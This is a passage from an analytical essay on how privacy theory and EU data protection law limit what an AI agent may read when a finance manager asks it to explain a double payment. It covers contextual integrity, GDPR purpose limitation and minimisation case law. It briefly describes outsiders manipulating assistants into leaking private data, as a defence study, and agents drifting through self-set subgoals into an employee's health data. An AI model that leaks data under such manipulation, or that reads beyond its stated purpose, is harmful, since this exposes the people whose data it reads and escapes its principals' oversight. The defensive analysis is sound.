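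### Mixed documents and combined clues

The clerk's email contains both a diagnosis and a list of invoices. Norms apply to types of information, so the manager's agent could in principle receive the list without the diagnosis. But something has to read the email to separate them. If another program does this, the agent sees less, but the company has still processed the diagnosis.

Harmless pieces of information can also combine into a sensitive one. Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison about a priest at a party, who mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Another guest greets the priest and reveals that he was the first to confess. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both can identify him. In a real case, the department store Target worked out which customers were pregnant from their purchases.

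In the double-payment case, a colleague's initials might replace the clerk's in the log for three weeks, and the shared folder might hold a taxi receipt for a trip to a cancer clinic. An agent could infer from these that the clerk has cancer without ever opening the mailbox, so leaving the mailbox off a fixed list of sources does not reliably protect the clerk's health information.

Nissenbaum argues that the norms for pieces of information do not carry over to what someone infers from them. If people accept Facebook learning a user's sexual orientation only from the user's own posts, then inferring it from a list of friends breaks that norm. An agent that tells the manager about the clerk's probable illness is passing on health information, even if it has read only a log and a receipt, so what it may put in its answer depends on the norms for health information.

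The argument is harder to apply to reading. Nissenbaum suggests that when pieces of information are revealing in combination, this can justify stricter limits on the pieces themselves, as happened with US social security numbers once their role in identity fraud became clear. The company could restrict taxi receipts in the same way, but only if it knows which receipts will matter, and that depends on what else the agent has read. Lahjouji and Colaco found that the two privacy risks agents are least protected against are inferences from combined data and inferences across several sessions. Of the safeguards they surveyed, only information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks them as the data are combined, covers both.

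### Whether reading is a flow

It is also unclear whether anything flows when an agent opens an email. Nissenbaum defines a flow as information passing from one party to another. Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, similarly lists transmission, transfer and distribution "from one party to another, or others" (quoted on an Internet2 page). The clerk's email is already on the company's mail system. If the agent is just a tool of the company, no new party receives anything until the agent answers the manager. Spam filters scan every message in a similar way, and few employees feel anyone has read their mail.

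Unlike a spam filter, an agent can tell a manager anything it has read in the mail, so for practical purposes the manager is the reader. If an outside company runs the model, that company also receives the email. Nissenbaum's examples support treating collection by machine as significant. She distinguishes a passer-by who sees someone's house from a Google Street View car that photographs it.

The more convincing view is that reading is a flow, but it leaves open who receives the information. If the recipient is the manager, the agent may open only what the manager may open, which probably excludes the mailbox. If the recipient is the agent, in a role of its own like that of an auditor who reads widely in confidence and reports only on the accounts, it may read more than it may pass on. The second option suits a search better, but it depends on the agent keeping what it reads confidential,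 and people have far less experience with agents than with auditors.

### No settled norms for agents

Nissenbaum's method normally starts with an existing norm, but no workplace has had agents long enough to settle on norms about which mailboxes they may read. She accepts that many new practices have no clear predecessor. In such cases, an evaluator can describe the information flow by its five parameters and go straight to considering interests, values and purposes.

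The method gives a plausible result for the mailbox. The manager wants an explanation and the company wants accurate accounts. The clerk and the people who wrote to the clerk lose some privacy, and it is unfair to them if they never learn of the search. Employees also need to be able to write candidly to one another. A company might conclude that an agent may search the mailbox for the supplier's name as a last resort, if employees know beforehand that this can happen. Others might reasonably require the clerk's consent, and the method provides no weights to settle the disagreement.

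The evaluation also takes time and discussion, so a company can do it once for a type of task, such as investigating payments, but not for every message while the agent waits. An employer has much more influence than a clerk over which practices become normal. Nissenbaum acknowledges the objection that norms often become established because they suit the powerful, and hopes a careful evaluation will expose such cases.

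### AirGapAgent chooses the data first

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), a system from Google researchers, chooses which data to share before the main model sees anything. It is meant to stop outsiders from talking an assistant into revealing private information, for example by inventing an emergency while the assistant is booking a restaurant. One language model, called the minimiser, receives the user's task and data and selects the items that are appropriate to share for that task. A second, the main model, talks to the outsider and has access only to the selected items. The outsider's messages never reach the minimiser, so they cannot affect the selection.

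The researchers tested the system on eight tasks and 20 invented people, each with a profile of 26 fields such as age, medications and favourite food. Given the whole profile, Gemini Ultra protected 94.4% of the information it should have withheld when outsiders asked plainly, but only 45.2% when they tried to manipulate it. With the minimiser, the figures were 97.2% and 96.7%. The minimiser also made the assistant somewhat less helpful, as it shared 88.7% of the appropriate information in response to plain questions instead of 98.9%. These results are for the easier part of the test. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for what was appropriate, which favours agents that use the same model. One label allowed a job recruiter to learn the applicant's holiday preferences.

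The minimiser needs a specific task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as recommendations, instead of a full description, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For film recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50%. The finance manager specifies what she wants to know but not which documents contain it, and a minimiser would need the latter.

It also needs data that somebody has already sorted. Anyone can tell what type of data a field called "medications" holds without reading the value. The researchers chose such profiles for simplicity, but note that a user's data could include emails and documents. The minimiser would have to read every message in the clerk's mailbox to decide which ones the agent may read. This would protect the clerk from a careless answer, but would not reduce how much the company's software reads.

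A search also produces clues that the minimiser did not have when it selected the data. If the invoice has the note "as agreed by email", the agent has to ask for more data. *AirGapAgent* lets the assistant or the outsider make such requests to the user. That works well when the data are the user's own, but here the user is the manager and the messages belong to other people.

### Rules that stand in for norms

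AirGapAgent applies the theory only in part. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine works that use contextual integrity with language models and compares them with four of the theory's central claims: privacy is appropriate information flow, appropriate flows follow norms, a flow has five parameters, and norms need ethical evaluation. Seven of the nine used all five parameters. Only one adopted the theory's definition of privacy, and none used genuine norms or evaluated them ethically.

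*AirGapAgent* met only the requirement about parameters. Its default instruction is to share the information necessary for the user's goal, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu classify as data minimisation. Contextual integrity, by contrast, has no general preference for less information. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced norms with simple instructions and left a fuller analysis to future work. For the finance manager, this substitution means that the system relies on an assumption about what the task requires.

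Other works in the review used laws or surveys in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Surveys record preferences, which can conflict with a norm that serves everyone, such as the duty to report certain diseases. This is a fair criticism of what the works claim to measure, but a computer cannot apply a norm that nobody has written down, so every working system needs some substitute. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the theory can be useful alone, if researchers do not claim to have protected privacy in its full sense, and suggest that experts from research, government and industry work out norms together.

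### Privacy Conductor reads only labels

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of rules to a person or institution with the authority to make them. It describes a system that puts a gate between a language model and an organisation's documents. Each document has a label with the roles that may receive it, its sensitivity and the person it concerns. For sensitive documents, the requester must have both a permitted role and a recorded relationship with the person concerned, such as being their doctor. The gate is an ordinary program with fixed rules, and it checks these conditions before the model receives the document, without reading the contents.

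The researchers tested the gate with 105 synthetic documents, mostly clinical, and 24 invented people, which gave 2,520 combinations of person and document. It permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This was expected, since the gate only applies the labels. The more informative test replaced the human labels with labels from language models, in seven configurations. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of documents, but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate permitted 9 to 64 combinations that the policy refused, and refused 26 to 100 that the policy permitted.

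The models were also inconsistent. When they labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents can show how sensitive it is, but do not determine who should receive it. Some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, since one person wrote the reference labels, but the inconsistency does not depend on those labels. A majority vote over the five attempts gave little or no improvement for the two models with reported results.

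The gate allows or blocks each reading before it happens, and an auditor can trace any mistake to a particular label or relationship. But somebody has to label every document first, and few companies will do this for 600 messages in a clerk's mailbox. Labels also cover whole documents. The clerk's email contains both the diagnosis and the list of invoices, so the gate would have to release both or withhold both.

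Another difficulty is that the gate's decision doesn't depend on the text of the request. Thornton and colleagues designed it this way so that nobody can gain access by clever wording. Instead, the recorded relationship between the requester and the subject "establishes need-to-know". This works fairly well for a doctor who treats a patient for years, because the doctor has a continuing reason to see the patient's records. The finance manager's reason lasts only as long as her question. If she has no recorded relationship with the clerk, the gate keeps the email closed even when the explanation can only be there. If she has one and her role is on the label, the gate opens the email whatever she asks. The company could record a relationship for one investigation and delete it afterwards, but somebody would have to decide, partway through the search, that the agent now had a good enough reason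 to read the clerk's mail.

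## Does a stated purpose say what an agent may read?

A stated purpose can settle which information is relevant to an agent's task, but not which files or messages the agent should open to find it. In the double-payment case, the purpose "find out why the supplier was paid twice" rules out using the clerk's mailbox to judge how hard the clerk works, but it does not settle whether the agent may open the mailbox.

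### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the purpose limitation principle, requires the purposes of collection to be "specified, explicit and legitimate" and prohibits later processing that is incompatible with them. The duty falls on the controller, who decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for doing so. In the example, the controller is the company. The ICO states that agents are not legal entities, so a company cannot shift the responsibility onto its agent.

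An agent that opens an email is usually reusing data, because the company already holds the message. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), held that any processing after the initial collection is "further" processing, whatever its purpose. If the new purpose is identical to the original one, the question of compatibility does not arise. If it is different, and neither consent nor a suitable law covers it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider at least five factors:

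- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they include special category data
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

A compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection, but it must still comply with the GDPR's other principles. One of these, data minimisation, limits how much data the agent may read, so a compatible purpose does not entitle the agent to read everything that might serve it.

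### How specific a purpose must be

The GDPR does not define "specified", but *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) discusses the word at length. The opinion came from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection before the GDPR. It interprets the directive that the GDPR replaced, which stated the purpose limitation principle in almost the same words.

According to the Working Party, the description of a purpose must be precise enough to show which kinds of processing it does and does not cover. Descriptions such as improving users' experience, marketing, IT security and future research are usually not precise enough. A longer description is not always better, since a legalistic one may consist mainly of disclaimers. A controller may group related operations under one overall purpose, but should not use a broad purpose to justify processing only remotely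 related to the original aim.

The purpose must also be explicit, so that the controller's staff, its contractors, the authorities and the people concerned all understand it the same way. The controller must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data and be able to show that it did, so an auditor can check this. If the stated purpose is missing or misleading, the authorities work out the real one from the facts. For example, if a manager asks about a double payment in order to build a case against the clerk, wording the request innocently does not make her search lawful.

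The Working Party's standard concerns kinds of processing, though, not individual documents. A purpose can fully meet it and still not determine which of 600 unopened messages the agent may read.

### Three ways to state the manager's purpose

Suppose the company tells the agent to "help the finance team". Salaries, contracts and the clerk's private opinion of the supplier could all help the finance team. An auditor could hardly name anything the agent might read that falls outside this purpose, so it has the same defect as "improving users' experience". The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to cover every operation an agent might perform. The temptation is understandable, because nobody knows in advance which operations an open-ended search will involve.

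"Compare the March invoice numbers" has the opposite defect. It makes clear that the agent needs the log and the invoices and may not read the clerk's mailbox, and anyone can check afterwards whether the agent obeyed. But whoever wrote it had to guess that somebody entered the same invoice twice. The guess is sensible, but if the two payments have different invoice numbers, the agent will correctly report that it found no duplicate, and the manager still won't know why there were two payments. She can then give a new instruction, but only by choosing the next source herself.

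"Find out why the supplier was paid twice" avoids both defects. It identifies the supplier, the event and what the manager wants to know, which is probably specific enough for the Working Party. A reviewer can use it to sort items that the agent has read. An email about a disputed March invoice is relevant, and one about another supplier's prices probably isn't. But a company could state this purpose whether it gives its agent only the payment log or every mailbox. Relevance depends on what a message contains, which the agent finds out by reading it.

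The company could add the sources to the sentence, so that it reads "find out why the supplier was paid twice, using the log, the folder and the clerk's March emails with the supplier". That is a better instruction, but the added words are an access list. They have the usual weakness of such lists, and the company did not derive them from the purpose. The planning account of Tschantz and colleagues does connect a purpose to reading particular sources, but only by using probabilities and costs that are not part of the purpose.

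### The Digi judgment

The *Digi* case shows how much the wording of a purpose matters when a company reuses data. Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault in April 2018. It corrected the errors but forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi he had accessed data on about 322,000 people. The Hungarian data protection authority fined the company about €248,000 because it had kept the test database for nearly 18 months without a purpose.

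Digi argued that the test database had kept customers' data accessible until the company corrected the errors. On this description, the database served the original purpose of concluding and performing subscription contracts. The authority described a different purpose, testing and correcting errors. The Court of Justice of the EU relied on the authority's narrower description because the Hungarian court that referred the case had found that Digi created the database for tests and corrections.

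If a company describes its purposes generally enough, every reuse has the same purpose as the original collection and none has to pass the compatibility test. The company could claim, for instance, that its mail system and its agent both serve "the running of the business". The judgment gives a court good reason to reject that claim and ask what the agent was doing in the mailbox.

Digi nevertheless won on compatibility, subject to checks by the Hungarian court. Errors in the customer database could harm the service customers had paid for, so correcting them was closely connected with the contracts, and customers would have expected it. The Court explained that the factors in Article 6(4) reflect the need for "a specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes. Investigating a double payment seems to have such a link with the reason a company keeps a payment log, since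 a company that pays suppliers also has to correct payment mistakes.

Digi lost on how long it could keep the copy. Under the separate principle of storage limitation, it could keep the test data only as long as the tests and corrections required, and the Court treated Digi's claim that it had kept the data by oversight as irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the finance manager's company should delete the agent's copies of the clerk's emails, and any notes about their contents, once it no longer needs them to explain the payment. An auditor still needs a record of the search, but the record can list which messages the agent opened and why, without reproducing them.

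### Emails written for another purpose

The five factors give different results for different things that the agent might read:

| Factor | Payment log | Clerk's emails with the supplier | Clerk's email about sick leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link between purposes | Close, because the company keeps the log to manage payments | Close, because the emails deal with the invoices | Partial, because only the list of invoices bears on the payment |
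| Context | Staff expect somebody to check the accounts | Depends on what the company has told staff about searches | The clerk wrote to a colleague in confidence |
| Nature of the data | Names beside entries | Mostly business, with some private remarks | Health data |
| Consequences | The company may trace a mistake to an employee | The same | The manager may learn about an illness |
| Possible safeguards | Limit the search to March | Search by supplier and date | Leave the diagnosis out of the answer |

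The assessment is stricter because the clerk is an employee. The Article 29 Working Party tells controllers to consider the balance of power between themselves and the people concerned, and to assess more strictly where those people had little choice. An employee can hardly refuse to use the company's mail system. The Working Party also lists communication data as information that needs special protection, even when it reveals nothing about health.

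The law does not fix how much each factor counts. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's article on what followed *Digi* in Hungary, describes the factors as examples and says that meeting even one may be enough. On that reading, the list of invoices might alone justify reading the email about sick leave. This looks too generous, because the Court told the Hungarian judges to consider the criteria together with all the circumstances of the case, and it mentioned the apparent absence of sensitive data as one of the points in Digi's favour.

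The table also sorts messages by their contents, so a company that relies on it has the same problem as with contextual integrity. The agent may have to open a message to find out which column it belongs in.

### Goals that the agent sets itself

An agent working on the manager's question will give itself smaller goals. It may try to find out who entered the second payment, then why the clerk was away that week, then whether the clerk has made similar mistakes before. Nobody at the company stated these goals, but they determine what the agent reads. The ICO expects that more capable agents may seek out new personal information about people without their knowledge, or reuse information that an organisation collected for another purpose.

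The controller has to specify the purpose, so an agent cannot create a new one itself. Each subgoal is therefore either a step towards the stated purpose or a new purpose that the company has not approved. Finding out who entered the second payment is a step. Looking for the clerk's earlier mistakes is usually a new purpose, because the manager asked about one payment and knowing about those mistakes would mainly help her evaluate an employee. The agent may need the dates of the absence, which show who was handling the invoices, but it rarely needs the reason.

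Subgoals can also drift from the original question. An agent examining a payment may look into who entered it, then the clerk's absence, then the illness behind the absence, and then how often the clerk is ill. Each goal is close to the one before it, so a check that compares each goal only with the previous one would approve them all. The company should instead compare each subgoal with the manager's original question. This follows the Working Party's approach, which calls for a more thorough assessment the further a new use is from the purpose for which the data was collected.

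The company could require the agent to write one sentence on how a subgoal would help explain the payment. "If the clerk was away, a colleague may have paid the invoice again" would be a reasonable sentence. It's hard to think of an equally good reason to look up how often the clerk is ill. But a language model can produce a plausible sentence for almost anything, so somebody other than the agent has to judge whether the reason is good enough.

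The agent may also find something by accident, such as an email that suggests the clerk accepted a gift from another supplier. Reporting the gift would serve a new purpose and could have serious consequences for the clerk. Purpose limitation does not automatically forbid this. The Working Party accepts unforeseen uses of data if they pass the compatibility test. The agent should not apply that test halfway through a search for something else.

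### What regulators ask of agents

The UK and the EU have separate laws, but the principle is much the same. The ICO wants organisations to have a specified purpose for each stage of developing and using an agent. They must also have a "justifiable reason" for the agent to access and use information, and the chance that the information might be useful later does not count. By that standard, the finance manager's company cannot justify giving the agent access to mailboxes just because they often contain explanations.

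The organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how to put this into practice. Many wanted the user to choose at the start which information and systems an agent may access for a specific purpose. Some suggested granting more access gradually, once the agent had proved it worked correctly. Others preferred to give agents more information from the beginning, because context helps them perform better. They also expected open-ended agents to make it harder to comply with data minimisation. The ICO suggests choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully, masking personal information, and having the agent ask a person for permission. It admits that it is unclear which technical measures will let agents work effectively while processing data appropriately.

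Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, asks for access policies for each processing activity. If paying suppliers and managing staff absences are separate activities, such a policy would keep an agent investigating payments out of the personnel files. It gives less guidance on the clerk's mailbox, which serves both activities.

In a statement of 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person. The people who write to that person will probably not know that an agent may read their messages. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The Commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and obtained commitments from the companies not to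 do it.

The Commission limits these conclusions to training and is still assessing other issues that agents raise, so the statement does not prohibit an agent from reading a mailbox to answer a question. The statement illustrates how purpose limitation works best. If the supplier of the finance manager's agent kept the clerk's emails to improve its models, that would be a different purpose from explaining a payment, and an auditor could see this without knowing which emails the agent had needed.

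### Rules for collecting data that nobody has seen

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has dealt with a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern companies that copy large parts of the internet to train AI models and cannot know beforehand what each page contains. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October.

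The EDPB distinguishes two ways of scraping. In targeted scraping, the company collects only pages that meet stated criteria, such as a language, a topic or a web address ending in europa.eu. In untargeted scraping, the software follows the links it discovers and adds new pages to its queue, so the company is more likely to have "limited knowledge" of the personal data it collects. An agent's search resembles untargeted scraping because the agent follows references from one document to the next.

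The EDPB's recommended measures do not require a list of pages. Before collection, the company should define precise criteria, make an inventory of the data, and exclude data categories it does not need, as well as websites that typically contain sensitive data. During and after collection, it can filter out items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and anonymise the rest where feasible.

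The finance manager's company could adapt most of these measures. The criterion might cover messages from February to April that mention the supplier or one of the two payments. The agent would skip mail folders named after personnel matters, and a filter would mask identity numbers before the text reached the model. The agent could follow references only if they concerned this supplier, just as a crawler can be limited to links within one website. The company can set all of these rules before the search, and an auditor can check them afterwards.

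The comparison is limited because the guidelines cover only AI training and only data from outside the organisation, so they do not apply to the clerk's mailbox. A model also loses almost nothing if a filter removes one useful page in a million from its training data, but the manager's search fails if a filter removes the one email that explains the payment. A filter that recognises the format of a telephone number will not recognise a diagnosis in an ordinary sentence.

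In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice ruled on links to sensitive data in search results. The EDPB considers that this judgment can be relevant when a scraper collects sensitive data incidentally, if the company has taken measures to prevent their collection and spread. A similar argument might protect a company whose agent accidentally opened the email about sick leave despite reasonable precautions. That extension would be untested, and the EDPB requires a case-by-case assessment even for scraping.

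### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has not changed these rules, but it is negotiating a change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

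The proposed amendment to Article 5(1)(b) concerns reuse for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics. The current text already says that such reuse is not to be considered incompatible with the original purpose. The Commission's version, which Compliance & Risks prints beside the current one, would treat it as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal also widens the definition of scientific research, and that commercial AI development could benefit. According to the Council of the EU, a draft by its presidency from earlier in 2026 tried to narrow the definition with criteria such as independence, a contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. Neither version of the article would help the finance manager, because an inquiry into one payment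 is not research.

Another part of the package, a new article in the member states' text, could matter more. The privacy group noyb criticises it in *AI* (2026), saying it would automatically give companies a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". White describes the changes more mildly, as clarifications of the legal basis for AI training that keep appropriate safeguards. Even if noyb is right, a legal basis is only one of the GDPR's requirements. The Court held in *Digi* that processing must also comply with the principles in Article 5, so a company would still have to state a purpose and keep to it.

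### Whether data protection law fits agents

Critics argue that the law assumes controllers know things they cannot know. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the scraping guidelines, points out that the GDPR assumes a controller knows what it collects, from whom and why. That assumption fails for untargeted crawling, yet the EDPB imposes duties, such as setting precise collection criteria, that only a controller with this knowledge could easily fulfil. The objection also applies to open-ended search, since the manager's company cannot say what is in the clerk's messages before the agent reads them.

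The EDPB accepts that it is "not obvious" how a company can account for a dataset whose contents it cannot fully determine, but insists that the company must. Regulators can defend this position by arguing that nobody has to use the technology. The ICO observes that organisations may not fully control how an agent behaves, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. The Article 29 Working Party had already argued in 2013 that weakening purpose limitation in response to changes in data processing would be a dangerous mistake.

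The critics' objection is stronger for web crawling than for the manager's agent. A crawler's operator may not know whose data it is collecting or what the data is about. The company knows whose mailbox it is, why it wants to search it and roughly who writes to the clerk. It doesn't know only what the messages contain, and purpose limitation does not require it to know that in advance. The company can comply by stating a specific purpose, assessing the reuse of supplier correspondence and preventing other uses. It could still let the agent read every message in the mailbox, unless reading them all is more than the purpose requires.

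## What do European courts mean by no more data than necessary?

The Court of Justice of the EU treats a use of personal data as unnecessary if the organisation could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. This test rules out opening everything at once, and a company can use it to set useful limits on an agent's search, such as a time period and a group of people. But the Court has not explained how to choose which message to open next.

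The test comes from the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) requires the data to be sufficient for the purpose of the processing, relevant to it and "limited to what is necessary". Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with this and for being able to show that it does. A stated purpose did not settle whether the agent may read all 600 messages in the clerk's mailbox, so the answer depends on what "necessary" means. There are few judgments to consult. IPCuria's *All preliminary rulings*, an index of the Court's data protection cases, lists seven under data minimisation between June 2021 and September 2025, although it does not classify every case.

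### Looking for a less intrusive way

The Court explained the test in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021). Latvian law required the road safety authority to disclose a driver's penalty points to anyone who supplied the driver's national identification number. Latvia argued that disclosure improved road safety by exposing persistent offenders and encouraging everyone to obey the rules.

The Court accepted the aim and agreed that data minimisation does not forbid all disclosure to the public. But a measure is not necessary if its aim "can reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights less. EU countries had many such means, including driving bans, awareness campaigns and compulsory training, and the Court had no evidence that the Latvian legislature had examined them. The law also exposed occasional offenders, although Latvia wanted to identify persistent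 ones. Nor did the Court see evidence that publishing the points, rather than the points system itself, had caused any fall in accidents.

A less intrusive alternative counts against a measure only if it works about as well. The finance manager's company therefore does not have to exclude the mailbox just because a search without it would be less intrusive. But the company must also consider alternatives outside the agent's tools. If the clerk is at work and nobody suspects fraud, the manager can ask the clerk what happened. She can also ask the supplier for a statement of account. A designer can easily overlook both options because neither is a source the agent can open. Asking the clerk may not work as well as searching, since the clerk may have forgotten, but the company should have a reason for not asking.

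### Searching for something unknown

*SS SIA* is closer to the manager's problem, because the organisation that wanted the data did not know what it would find. In August 2018 the Latvian tax authority wrote to a company that ran a classified advertising website. According to the Danish law firm Horten's article *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*, the authority asked the company to restore the authority's access to the identification numbers of the cars on the site and to provide information on every advertisement placed in the passenger car section between 14 July and 31 August. From then on, it wanted either direct access or a monthly delivery of data, with no end date.

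Mikiver and Siitam (2024) point out in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* that the authority wanted the data to find out which sellers might be breaking the tax rules, not to investigate a particular offence.

The Court ruled in February 2022 that the GDPR does not in principle prevent such requests. But the data must be necessary for the specific purposes of the request, and the period covered must be no longer than strictly necessary (Wahl, 2022, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*). As Mikiver and Siitam note, the Court accepted that even collecting data without a time limit might be permissible.

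A company can therefore have a legitimate reason to search without knowing what it will find, but it should be able to justify the period it chooses. This is easier for the finance manager than for the tax authority. Her question concerns two payments in March, and the search can end when she has an answer. The tax authority's search had no obvious end because it could always expect new advertisements.

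The website's owner also had a reason to resist the request. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, warns in *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022) that companies risk breaching the GDPR if they hand over data without examining the request. The finance manager's company already holds the clerk's mailbox, so no outside company will question the agent's request. It may go unexamined unless the finance manager's company assigns someone to review it.

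### All the data, without a time limit

In *Schrems v Meta*, the Court considered Meta, which runs Facebook and used almost all the data it had, including data from outside the platform. Maximilian Schrems, a data protection activist, accepted Facebook's new terms in 2018. According to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), he said he then regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay people.

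The Court held in October 2024 that a social network may not use all the personal data it has collected to target advertisements, without limits on the data's age or type (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21*, 2024). Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

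An agent's designer can infer fairly directly from this that a search needs a date range and a restriction on the types of data, even if the company already holds everything. A permanent index of all staff emails, which the agent consults for every question, would be hard to reconcile with the judgment. The comparison is imperfect, because advertising continues indefinitely while the manager has one question. The remark about the panel discussion also suggests that, even if the clerk has told the whole office about an illness, the agent may not collect other information about the clerk's health from the company's files.

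The Court did not specify a number of months or list the permitted types of data. The judgment makes clear that having no limits is unlawful, but it does not establish whether a search of the clerk's mail should cover three months or twelve.

### Useful but not indispensable

*Mousse* concerned a much smaller piece of data, the customer's title. The French railway's booking company, SNCF Connect, required customers who bought tickets online to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The association Mousse challenged this before the French data protection authority, and the case reached the Court.

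The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-394/23* (2025), says that collecting customers' titles is "not objectively indispensable", in particular when the aim is to personalise commercial communication. The company could use a generic form of address instead, according to The Brussels Times' *Gender identification 'not essential' for buying transport tickets, EU court rules*. A commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *ECJ tightens standards for the criteria of necessity* (2025), adds that social customs do not count when a court assesses necessity, and that the controller must show necessity separately for each service. The blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law notes that being able to object later does not make unnecessary collection acceptable.

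Some of the data an agent could read would be useful in the same limited way. The agent might learn from the clerk's older emails which abbreviations the clerk uses for suppliers and then search a little faster, but the company can do without this. The company also cannot justify opening the whole mailbox by saying that its auditors have always done so, or by promising that the clerk may object afterwards.

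But "indispensable" is an awkward standard for a search, because an agent usually has to open some messages that it turns out not to need. SNCF Connect didn't have this problem because it knew what a title was before it asked for one. For a search, it makes more sense to ask whether opening a message was indispensable to finding the explanation, given what the agent knew at the time. The *Mousse* judgment does not rule out this approach, but the Court did not have to consider it.

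### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Court clarified how data minimisation relates to proportionality, the broader principle that limits interference with fundamental rights. Under that principle, a measure must pursue a legitimate objective, it must interfere with rights no more than strictly necessary, and the interference must not be excessive compared with the objective.

The case, *NTH Haustechnik*, began when a German heating company logged into a former employee's private eBay account with her user name and password and found that she had sold goods the company said it owned. A labour court asked whether it could consider this evidence even if the company had obtained it unlawfully.

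The Court answered that neither the GDPR nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prevents this. According to its *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026*, a court that complies with data minimisation when choosing which data to use satisfies the first two conditions of proportionality. Other GDPR provisions, especially those on the legal basis for processing, help to satisfy the third. The court therefore does not have to assess proportionality separately for each processing operation. But before it discloses the data to the parties or anyone else, it must check that they are limited to what is necessary. ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the court may have to anonymise some of the data or restrict access.

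This is encouraging for a company that would like to weigh the clerk's interests once for all payment inquiries instead of before every email. *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026), an article by the German law firm Heuking, describes the judgment as particularly relevant to employers who examine email accounts and log files. But the ruling concerns courts, which have a legal duty to decide on the evidence before them and must still comply with data minimisation. A company looking into a double payment will more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which it then has to weigh against the clerk's.

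The judgment also makes it more important to control in advance what an agent reads, because a court may be able to use evidence against the clerk even if the agent found it by reading too much. EU law does not generally require courts to let a party rely on GDPR breaches that harmed people outside the case, so the clerk might be unable to object in court that the agent had read messages from the supplier's staff.

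Another judgment from June 2026, *Darashev*, concerned a Bulgarian police officer who had been a suspect in a robbery investigation. The authorities suspended the investigation without charging him, and his employer kept this information in his personnel file. According to the same digest, a legal obligation may justify keeping it if the obligation is clear, foreseeable and proportionate, but the officer may be able to have the data erased once they are no longer necessary. A private company without such an obligation would find it harder to justify keeping an agent's suspicions about the clerk after the search.

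### Limits for the double-payment search

The company could turn these judgments into the following limits:

| Dimension | Main source | Limit for the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less intrusive alternative | *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* | Try the log and the folder before the mailbox, and consider asking the clerk or the supplier |
| Time span | *SS SIA*, *Schrems v Meta* | Search messages from February to April, and end access when the manager has an answer |
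| Type of data | *Schrems v Meta*, *Mousse* | Read about invoices and payments, and do not look for the reason for an absence |
| Group of people | *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* | Start with messages between the clerk and this supplier, and leave out other employees' mailboxes |
| Burden of proof | Article 5(2) | Record what the agent has tried and why it was not enough before opening a more intrusive source |

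Every email has a date, a sender and recipients, so ordinary mail software can enforce the limits on time and people without showing the agent any message text. An auditor can check those limits in the same way. The limit on the type of data is harder to enforce, because something has to read a message to tell what type of data it contains.

The email about the clerk's sick leave shows how these limits can conflict with the task. The clerk sent it to a colleague, so a search of messages between the clerk and the supplier would not find it. This protects the diagnosis but also hides the email's list of open invoices. If that search finds nothing, the company can extend it to the clerk's messages to the colleague. The agent may then find both the explanation and the diagnosis.

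The judgments support starting with the narrower group and require the company to justify adding the colleague, but they do not establish how much evidence the company needs. An agent might have seen the colleague's initials beside the second payment, which would be a good reason to look at the handover. It might also want to look only because it has found nothing and is running out of places to search.

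### Known data and late judgments

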